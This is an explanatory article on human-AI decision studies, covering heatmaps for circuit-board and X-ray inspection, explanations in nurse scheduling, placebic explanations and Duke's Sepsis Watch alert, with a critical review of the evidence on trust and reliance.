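Workers with only the score reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, below the 95.6% the AI achieved alone. They often overruled the AI when it was right. Workers with the heatmap reached 96.3%, and nearly three-quarters of them were more accurate than the AI. They also found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for workers without the heatmap. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

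### Chest X-rays

The medical experiment ran online in early 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who had 13.5 years' experience on average. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one lesion, for a total of 5,650 assessments. The screen showed the X-ray and an enlarged view but no reference image, and some radiologists also saw the heatmap.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
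|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The heatmap made both factory workers and radiologists more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was right. When the advice was wrong, the heatmap helped workers overrule it but made radiologists less likely to do so.

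The radiologists still did better overall with the heatmap because the AI was usually right. They found the same share of lesions with or without it, so their whole gain came from wrongly flagging fewer healthy X-rays. Judging from the averages, radiologists without the heatmap flagged about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays as having a lesion, and those with it flagged about 10. The AI alone flagged three. Senoner and colleagues attribute the radiologists' extra false alarms to caution, because missing a lesion is much worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan.

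### Could they check the marked spot?

The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% may be partly due to chance. The AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop amounts to about a third of one X-ray per radiologist. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. All 113 radiologists saw the same five mistakes, and a different five might have given a different result. The safer conclusion is that the heatmap didn't help radiologists catch the AI's errors, and it's unclear whether it made them worse at it.

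That still leaves a contrast with the factory, where the AI also got exactly five images wrong. In both experiments, the AI raised three false alarms and missed two real problems.

Senoner and colleagues don't break down the overruled advice by type of error, but limits can be calculated from their averages. Radiologists found about 6.3 of the seven lesions. The AI had flagged only five, so the radiologists must have caught at least 1.3 of the two it missed. Those with a heatmap overruled about 2.5 of the AI's five errors in total, so they rejected at most 1.2 of its three false alarms and accepted at least 60% of them. By contrast, the same arithmetic shows that workers with a heatmap rejected at least 95% of the false alarms.

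The most plausible reason is that the factory workers could check the marked spot. They could compare the component the heatmap highlighted with the same component on the reference photo and see whether the two matched. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch on an X-ray sees a faint shadow that might be a small lesion or a blood vessel crossing a rib, so knowing where to look doesn't settle the question. The highlighting may even make the shadow look more like a lesion.

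Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with non-experts recruited from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and the results support this explanation. The heatmap improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. That non-experts benefited almost as much suggests the check mostly requires eyesight and something to compare with.

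Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicted their reliance on AI better than the presence of an explanation did. In their own experiment, 240 participants who couldn't verify the AI's advice judged used-car prices with its help. The AI combined separate assessments of the car's photos and specifications. Participants followed it more when they could see that the two agreed, although it was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing a disagreement didn't change how much they followed it. The participants were not working experts, but a radiologist who half suspects a shadow and then sees the AI highlight it may also take the agreement as proof.

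The AI's accuracy is a weaker explanation. The AI was wrong on one circuit board in 40 and one X-ray in ten, so if rare errors made people complacent, the factory workers should have missed more of them than the radiologists did. Accuracy may still matter indirectly, because Grad-CAM's heatmap comes from the same network whose prediction the radiologist is checking. When the network mistakes a rib for a lesion, the heatmap will probably highlight the rib. The circuit-board heatmap has less of this problem because it is made by comparing the photo with real boards.

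The settings also differed. The factory workers were at their own workplace, inspecting familiar products on a screen like the one they normally use. The radiologists worked online for a flat fee, without the patients' histories. Any of these differences could have made the radiologists less willing to disagree with the AI's findings, and the study can't separate their effects from the difficulty of checking.

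### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The heatmap can also draw attention away from the real problem. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024), participants in a simulated chocolate factory checked trays of chocolate bars for faulty ones. They always saw the AI's verdict, and half the time they also saw highlights. The highlights made people faster. They improved accuracy when they marked the actual fault, but reduced it when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere.

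Another chocolate experiment, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* (2025), found that highlights made participants discard more chocolate when faults were large but hard to notice, and less when faults were small but obvious. This happened only when participants relied on the highlights without looking at the original image, so giving people the original image to check helps only if they look at it.

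A misplaced highlight can warn users who do check it that the AI may be wrong. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers four algorithms that classify polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The more of the polyp the heatmap covered, the more often the AI was right. A doctor can see the polyp on the screen, so a heatmap that mostly covers the bowel wall is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. The study didn't test whether doctors would use this clue. It also doesn't help with the task radiologists had in the Senoner experiment, which was to decide whether there was anything there at all.

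Users also cannot tell by eye whether the highlighted area drove the AI's output. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly present heatmaps that mark "the right region" without testing whether the model relied on that region. A heatmap could mark the defect while the model was responding to something else, such as the lighting.

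### What studies from 2025 and 2026 found

Later research has mostly not matched the factory result, and the largest gain with a clear comparison is modest. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with marked regions and written reasons as well, in the terms dermatologists use. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than one extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because they saw the same images in both rounds, some of the gain could come from familiarity.

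In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The study doesn't isolate what the heatmaps added, because the radiologists had already seen the scans before the second reading, and because it didn't compare an AI verdict with a heatmap to the same verdict without one.

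Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Most of the explanations were heatmaps or similar. Clinicians usually gave them good ratings, and 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that it rose. The more rigorous studies were less encouraging about decisions:

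- In a study of 35 neurosurgeons by Jin and colleagues (2024), the AI's prediction raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.
- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, including maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy fell compared with the simplest version, and trust did not change.
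- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) studied 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without extra numerical information. People had designed these explanations by hand, so they were probably better than what real software produces.
- Carlile and colleagues (2020) put an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps into a working emergency department, where 45 physicians used it to look for COVID-19 pneumonia. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

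Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

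Individual differences may account for some of the disagreement. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) recorded how three radiologists responded to an AI's marks on chest X-rays. They accepted 83%, 99% and 85% of the correct marks. The radiologist who accepted 99% also accepted 67% of the false marks, while the other two each accepted only 8%. There seem to have been only about a dozen false marks, so the exact percentages for those mean little, but averaging the three radiologists' results would still hide how much they differed.

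In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI that gave explanations as text, a heatmap or both. Text alone caused significant overreliance, and adding the heatmap reduced it. This fits the idea that people benefit from explanations they can compare with the image. A sentence about a shadow in the left lung is hard to check until the reader knows which shadow it means.

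Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent results for explanations that prompt clinicians to make comparisons, such as similar past cases, altered images that would have changed the AI's verdict, and arguments for and against a diagnosis. In one study of 16 clinicians by Cabitza and colleagues (2024), similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Similar cases may help radiologists in some of the ways the reference photo helped the Siemens workers. Studies of these explanations are mostly small, though, and there are far fewer of them than studies of heatmaps.

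### What the experts say they want

In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists said the heatmap and the confidence level were the most essential features. One said the heatmap boosted their confidence "because I can see what it saw". Some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion, or what kind of lesion it had found, which a heatmap doesn't show.

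Participants in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) were much less keen on heatmaps. They found a plain box around the suspicious area easiest to understand, giving it an average rating of 3.67, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for the heatmap. They also gave the heatmap the lowest rating for helping them work quickly. That impression may be wrong, because radiologists in the study by Senoner and colleagues took about ten seconds per X-ray with or without the heatmap.

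Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) rated the heatmap the least satisfying of the explanations they tried. One said that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another said that it mostly highlighted the most obvious anatomy and too little of the neighbouring areas, where operating is most dangerous.

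In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions on the scan. Their confidence in the AI rose when its findings matched their own and fell when they found an error. But this explanation had a similar limit, because checking lesions one by one didn't show whether the AI had combined them into the right stage, and the stage was the advice they had to accept or reject.

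## Nurse planners who liked explanations but accepted no more advice

Researchers often ask professionals what they think of an explanation, but less often check whether it changes their decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, did both with 16 staff members at a hospital. Most spoke well of the explanations, but as a group they accepted 72 of 96 suggestions with explanations and 71 of 96 without.

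### Six changes to a shift plan

Hospital wards usually plan shifts four to ten weeks ahead. The ward manager has to put enough nurses on every early, late and night shift while respecting rest periods, qualifications and the nurses' wishes. Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward will need over the next 30 days and how many nurses will be off sick. It also suggests changes to an existing plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift.

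A neural network makes the forecasts, but the suggestions come from fixed rules. The software gives a plan penalty points for having too many or too few nurses on a shift, and for breaking scheduling rules such as the limit of five working days in a row. It then looks for single changes that lower the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each surplus nurse adds 2 points and each missing nurse adds 5. If Tuesday's early shift has one nurse too many and the late shift has one too few, moving a nurse from early to late removes 7 points. The software explains each suggestion by the part of the penalty that fell the most, so here the planner would read "reduction of understaffing".

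That line is an accurate model explanation, but it adds little, because a planner who reads that a nurse should have the day off can probably guess that the software classed the shift as overstaffed. The line doesn't give a root cause, such as why the ward will need fewer nurses that day.

Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were nurses who follow such plans. Everyone used two versions of the advice screen in random order, one with a reason under each suggestion and one without reasons. Each version had six suggestions to accept or decline. The plan came from a real ward, but the nurses in it had invented names.

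| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions (of 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Score on a trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

None of the differences in acceptance, confidence or trust was statistically significant. In both versions, people who felt more confident tended to accept fewer suggestions, perhaps because they relied on their own judgement.

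The interviews were more positive than the questionnaires, which participants filled in straight after using each version and which recorded no change. In the interviews, eleven participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice (the paper gives the number as five in one place and four in another). Only three complained, all about having too much to read. At least one participant reported higher trust by answering "Yes" when the interviewer asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust, and people find it easy to agree with a question like that.

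Three participants never noticed the reasons, which would have weakened any effect. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making the reasons shorter and more prominent, preferably inside the shift plan, with more detail on demand.

### Less time on the plan

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With or without reasons on the screen, they spent an average of about 162 seconds in total looking at the advice, the list of rule violations and the shift plan. When reasons were shown, they spent about 14 seconds longer on the advice and 20 seconds less on the plan. This change was statistically reliable when measured as a share of viewing time, but not in seconds.

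Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that planners read the software's reasons for a change instead of checking it, and so looked less at the plan they were changing. That may be right, but extra text takes time to read, and planners who were given reasons still spent over 100 seconds on the plan. The Siemens heatmap directed workers' attention to the circuit board itself, where they could check the advice, while the reasons in the nurse study directed planners' attention to the advice.

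It's unclear whether the planners lost anything by checking less. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted without separating good suggestions from bad, so we can't calculate overreliance or underreliance.

### How much 16 people can show

A null result from 16 people leaves room for effects that would matter in practice. Rollwagen and colleagues don't report how much each person's count changed between versions, so the uncertainty can only be estimated roughly. If a person's two counts correlate at about 0.5, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from about 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more, or from 13 percentage points lower acceptance to about 15 points higher. Heatmaps raised radiologists' acceptance of correct advice by about 10 points, and the nurse study could easily have missed an effect of that size. It can rule out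 a very large effect, at least for explanations this short.

The setting also limits the result, because all 16 participants worked at one hospital and the ward on the screen did not always match the size or rules of their own. The nurses on the schedule were invented, so accepting a change had no consequences. One participant pointed out that the software ignored colleagues' many wishes about their shifts. On a real ward, managers would probably decline more suggestions for that reason, with or without an explanation.

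Rollwagen and colleagues cite one system in real use, scheduling software with feature attributions that Shia and colleagues (2026) introduced for 156 nurses. Scheduling time and errors fell substantially, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the study compared the hospital before and after it adopted the whole system, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Nurses who already liked the software may also have been more inclined to read them.

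### A band around the forecast that planners misread

Before the advice task, the same 16 people used three versions of the forecast screen. One showed only a line for the forecast. Another added a lighter band around the line to show the 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value 95 times out of 100, so a wider band means a less certain forecast. The remaining version had the band and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what actually happened.

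Suppose the forecast is 10 nurses for Monday, with a band from 9 to 11, and 6 nurses for Tuesday, with a band from 3 to 9. Tuesday is more uncertain because its band is three times as wide. Many participants would have picked Monday as the more uncertain day, because they looked for the highest point of the band. When asked which day was the most certain, they looked for the lowest point. A note behind an info button explained that the width mattered, but people still made the mistake after reading it.

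Participants had no trouble with the rest of the screen. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, counting both missed days and wrongly named days as errors. The average score was at least 0.94 in every version for identifying the days that needed a change to the plan, but between 0.28 and 0.50 for the questions about uncertainty.

Average confidence fell from 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line to 3.94 with the band. It was 4.44 with the comparison of past forecasts, not significantly different from either. The comparison always came last, so practice could account for some of the recovery. One participant said they already felt more confident by the third time.

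The lower confidence looks like confusion, because people misread the band and were about as good at finding the days that needed action as before. The study cannot show whether the forecasts deserved less confidence, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the widths did not reflect how uncertain the forecasts were.

Some planners who understood the band didn't see the use of it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" The students in Vorm's workshop had ranked uncertainty among the things they most wanted to know, but they did not have to use it to plan a ward. Another participant suggested planning extra staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting such actions on the screen, which would turn the uncertainty into guidance. Nine participants wanted to know the reasons behind the forecast, such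 as why the software predicted more absences on a particular date. The prototype did not give these root causes.

Other studies that Rollwagen and colleagues cite found more benefit from showing uncertainty:

- Cao and colleagues (2024) found that people screening for skin cancer adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the AI's uncertainty appeared as a frequency, along the lines of "wrong in 20 of 100 cases like this".
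- Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) watched 17 lay people estimate house prices and found that uncertainty information made them think more carefully and rely less on the AI when they shouldn't.
- Some earlier experiments found that people could read prediction intervals without any instruction, and that the intervals raised their confidence.

Rollwagen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of user and display. A chart that works for lay volunteers may not work for ward managers, or the other way round.

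### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Participants in the nurse study who found the system more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. Rollwagen and colleagues treat this as a sign that explainability builds trust, but adding reasons to the advice raised neither rating. Someone who likes a system will probably rate it highly on both. The calculation also counted each participant five times, once per version.

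*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) examined the same relationship across the wider literature, screening 1,305 records published between 2017 and 2024 and combining the results of 90 studies. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22).

A correlation of 0 would mean that explainability doesn't help predict trust, and 1 would mean that it predicts trust perfectly. If 200 people were split into two equal groups by how explainable their AI system is, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 56 of the 100 people in the upper group had above-average trust, compared with about 44 in the lower group, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in trust that goes along with explainability, which is about 4%. Atf and Lewis call the relationship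 "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, and it is weak by their own scale.

The studies' results also varied a lot around the average, and about 78% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. Based on the published figures, the true correlation in a new study of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4.

It is also unclear how many of the 90 studies added an explanation and measured its effect. Atf and Lewis required statistics typical of questionnaire research, and 60 of the studies measured trust by survey, so some probably compared people's ratings of explainability with their ratings of trust, as in the 0.71 figure. The average therefore gives little information about acceptance.

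Trust can also depend on who made the tool. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool to calculate their carbon footprint. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it hardly changed their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

### Trust ratings with no decision attached

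*Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports a clearer effect on trust, from an experiment that did vary the explanation. Its 128 participants saw seven charts about AI predictions, on topics such as credit risk and bike rentals. They saw each chart once by itself and once with an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, average agreement with a statement of trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, equivalent to one in four answers moving up a point. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and this increase statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust.

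Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, and the experiment did not test whether they understood the models. It also had no version with an empty or irrelevant text, so some of the gain could come from having any text at all.

The explanations were also partly promotional. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where the source studies reported them, and the text beside the circuit-board heatmap ended with the gains at the Siemens factory. That heatmap was one of the two charts with the largest rises in both ratings. People may well have trusted it more because they had just read that it worked.

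Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured behaviour instead. They had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help and later choose, for each house, whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. One group got no explanation. Another saw scores for how much each feature of the house had affected the AI's estimate. The other two groups got counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the estimate. To use invented numbers, a single-value version might be "at 110 square metres, the predicted price would have passed €400,000", while a range version would give "between 105 and 120 square metres".

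Only the group that saw ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. Choosing the AI seems to have been a good decision, since people's own estimates tended to be further off. But the effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, and every group then chose the AI most of the time.

Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but their data don't support this. They found no statistically significant differences between the explanation types. Only ranges did significantly better than no explanation, which can happen even if all three types work about equally well. People who saw ranges were also no better at predicting the AI's output for new houses, so anything the ranges taught them about the model did not carry over.

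Reported and observed trust can even diverge. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust that people reported, and they lowered it for a classifier that was right 97% of the time. Yet with a classifier that was right 76% of the time, people's behaviour showed the highest rate of trust when the explanation closely matched the model's workings, a difference that would not have appeared in a questionnaire alone.

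### Reasons with nothing in them

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the planners took the reasons as reassurance without weighing them. They compare this to the effect of placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, and may reassure people just by being there.

The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university library. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

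| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a habit when little is at stake, so any reason persuades them, even an empty one, but that they consider the reason when the favour inconveniences them. If this also held for AI advice, empty reasons would work best on decisions that hardly matter.

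The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The critique in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, or five people out of 15, with a standard error of 14 points. The estimated difference in the effect between small and large favours has a standard error of 19 points, which makes it too noisy to rely on. In a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people gave way less often to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

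Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in both the group given empty explanations and the group given real ones. Both kinds of explanation raised reported trust by similar amounts.

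Here trust and behaviour moved together, but with only ten people in each group, a gap of four to zero arises by chance about one time in eleven. The supposedly empty explanation also had some content. It told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That gives no reason for the recommendation, but it does promise the best result, and several participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choices.

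Later tests have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they raised trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it came with plausible but bogus explanations. In an image-classification experiment in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

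Shymanski and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, because they measured both satisfaction and learning. Their 189 participants had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a US Social Security pension. They practised on ten cases with informative explanations, empty ones or none, and were then tested on ten more without help. Participants rated the informative and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those who had received informative explanations earned more bonus pay for accuracy in the test than either of the other groups. Those given empty explanations did no better than those given none.

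Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested the same idea with language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. They reported more confidence when given written explanations, but their accuracy did not improve on any of five tasks. Their confidence rose because they had a text, whatever its content. The explanations also seemed to make the models worse at spotting forecasts that were unreliable because the input was unusual. This is at most a hint about people, since a language model's confidence rating may have little in common with a ward manager's.

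The nurse study offers little support for the placebic reading. An empty reassurance should raise trust or acceptance, but the one-line reasons were true and raised neither. Only the planners' attention changed, possibly because there was more to read. Eiband and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that researchers compare explanations with an empty version as well as with none. A third screen with a line such as "this change improves the plan" under each suggestion would have shown whether the content of the reasons drew the planners' eyes.

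## A hospital sepsis alert whose model stays out of sight

Sepsis Watch warns staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina about patients who may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection that can damage organs and kill within hours. Unlike the ward planners' software, which gave a short reason for each suggestion, it gives no reasons for its risk scores. Nurses began using it in November 2018 and kept using it throughout a six-month pilot, so it is probably the strongest example of a system gaining acceptance without explaining its model.

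### From the patient's record to the doctor's decision

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives in the emergency department with a cough. The team that built the system describes what happens next in two papers, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues).

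1. Every five minutes, software copies new entries from his electronic record, such as his pulse, temperature, laboratory results and medication.
2. Once an hour, a neural network turns the record into a risk score, which estimates the chance that he will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. The network works through his stay one hour at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it can respond to a pulse that has been climbing all morning.
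3. A separate program checks every five minutes whether he meets the criteria already.
4. His card on a nurse's tablet turns black if he meets the criteria and red if his score is above 60%. Orange and yellow cards mark lower risks.
5. The nurse belongs to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse anywhere in the hospital. On seeing a red or black card, the nurse reads his chart and phones the emergency physician in charge of him.
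6. The physician decides whether to treat him for sepsis. If so, the nurse moves his card to a page that tracks each step of the standard treatment until staff have done it.

| | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everyone's scores and the model's overall behaviour, on a 55-inch screen in their office | Why the network gave a particular score |
| Rapid response nurse | The coloured card, a few key readings, the treatment checklist and the full record | Why the card is red |
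| Emergency physician | The patient and the full record | The app itself, because the nurse passes on the risk category by phone |

Staff did get some details about the model in a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that the team wrote in the style of a drug label. It lists the uses the model is unsuited to and warns that the model gives no rationale for its scores. It also reports an accuracy figure of 0.943 on six months of emergency visits, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 94% of the time.

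Even with a high figure of this kind, there can be many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. About four in five patients who score above the red threshold don't have it.

The network also triggers only some of the phone calls. Black cards come from a written rule, for which *Deployment of Sepsis Watch, a Deep Learning Sepsis Detection and Treatment Platform* lists three criteria: at least two standard signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and laboratory evidence of organ damage. Before launch, about 14 patients met the criteria on an average day and about seven were at high risk. Some of the 14 may have had red cards first, but many of the calls that physicians accepted must have been about patients they could check against the rule themselves.

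### Why the team left explanations out

Doctors do not agree on what sepsis is. The Duke team compared ten definitions before choosing one, and experts who review the same cases often reach different diagnoses. Sendak and colleagues ask what could count as an explanation when medicine only partly understands the condition. Their paper takes its title from a team member's remark that "the human body is a black box." Medicine's partial understanding of sepsis is a good argument against expecting a root-cause explanation, but a model explanation only has to show which readings raised the score, which is possible under any definition.

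A better reason is that knowing the cause would not change what staff do. US hospitals have to report how often they complete a standard treatment for sepsis, which is much the same whatever caused it. Sepsis Watch can therefore give useful guidance without identifying a cause, and that guidance comes from the national treatment rules, not from the network.

Sendak and colleagues also compare the score with a laboratory test. Doctors use blood results every day without knowing how the laboratory's machines produce them. They know how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and they rely on regulators to keep the tests reliable. On this view, a doctor can use a risk score in the same way.

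The comparison with a laboratory test is weak in two ways. First, regulators oversee laboratory tests, but the Duke team worked with officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device, so the hospital had to supply most of the assurance itself. Second, a lactate test measures one substance in the blood regardless of what the doctor suspects, while the Sepsis Watch score depends partly on which tests staff have already ordered and which drugs they have given.

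Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses at Duke. One physician would "bet you money" that ordering a blood culture would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The written rule, which includes a blood culture order, may have triggered some of those calls rather than the model, but either way the call repeated the physician's own suspicion.

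The team could also learn from an earlier failed alert, which had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from missed follow-up, not missed diagnosis. These are good reasons to have a nurse filter the alerts and track the treatment, but they have no bearing on whether the nurse should know why a card is red.

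### What took the place of an explanation

Sendak and colleagues sought to earn trust through local testing, early involvement of staff, respect for professional judgement and constant feedback. The developers trained the neural network on Duke's own records. In one comparison, with the model set to catch 80% of cases four hours ahead, it raised 1.4 false alarms for each true one, compared with 3.2 for an older warning score. For three months before launch, the system ran on live data, but nobody phoned physicians about its results. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold, and the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

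Front-line physicians had proposed the project, and two rapid response nurses helped design the screens. The first nurse to use the system on a shift had helped design it. In the last four weeks before launch, the statisticians and developers had little contact with staff. Clinicians with no formal IT role presented the tool to their colleagues as a home-grown solution to a problem at their hospital. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes how the team learned to give people different kinds of evidence. Managers wanted numbers, while doctors and nurses were more convinced by individual patients, so the team showed them cases where the model had succeeded or failed.

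Nurses could not diagnose or treat sepsis based on a card, and the physician's decision was final. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers met monthly to deal with complaints. The team released a new version of the app within about two months and later stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It also registered a clinical trial, appointed an outside safety board and discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve.

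All of this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting help from students and trainees. Another hospital would save very little of that time by copying only the decision to leave out explanations.

### The physicians who asked why

The evidence about how staff responded is mostly qualitative. Elish, an anthropologist with independent funding, studied the project from development through launch. The research included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Sandhu and colleagues conducted 15 interviews at least four months after launch.

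Nurses liked the app and trusted the model, mainly because they had seen it identify patients who turned out to have sepsis. Physicians trusted it less. They complained of false alarms and missed cases, and one had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Some asked the nurses how the model had reached its prediction, but the nurses couldn't explain it. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 article in Wired, quotes Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

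The nurses solved this by opening the patient's record before each call, which was not part of the original design, so that they could tell the physician what the patient had come in with and what the tests showed. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call such efforts repair work and argue that organizations rarely notice or value it. Sendak and colleagues concede that a clinical decision needs an explanation even if a model's output may not, and that connecting the two takes a lot of labour.

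So the physicians did get reasons to worry about the patient, though not from the software. They could check those reasons, which may have had nothing to do with why the card turned red.

Leaving out the model's reasons caused problems. According to the Wired article, one nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Nurses who saw a red card but little in the record to support it sometimes waited for more information before phoning, and so lost some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

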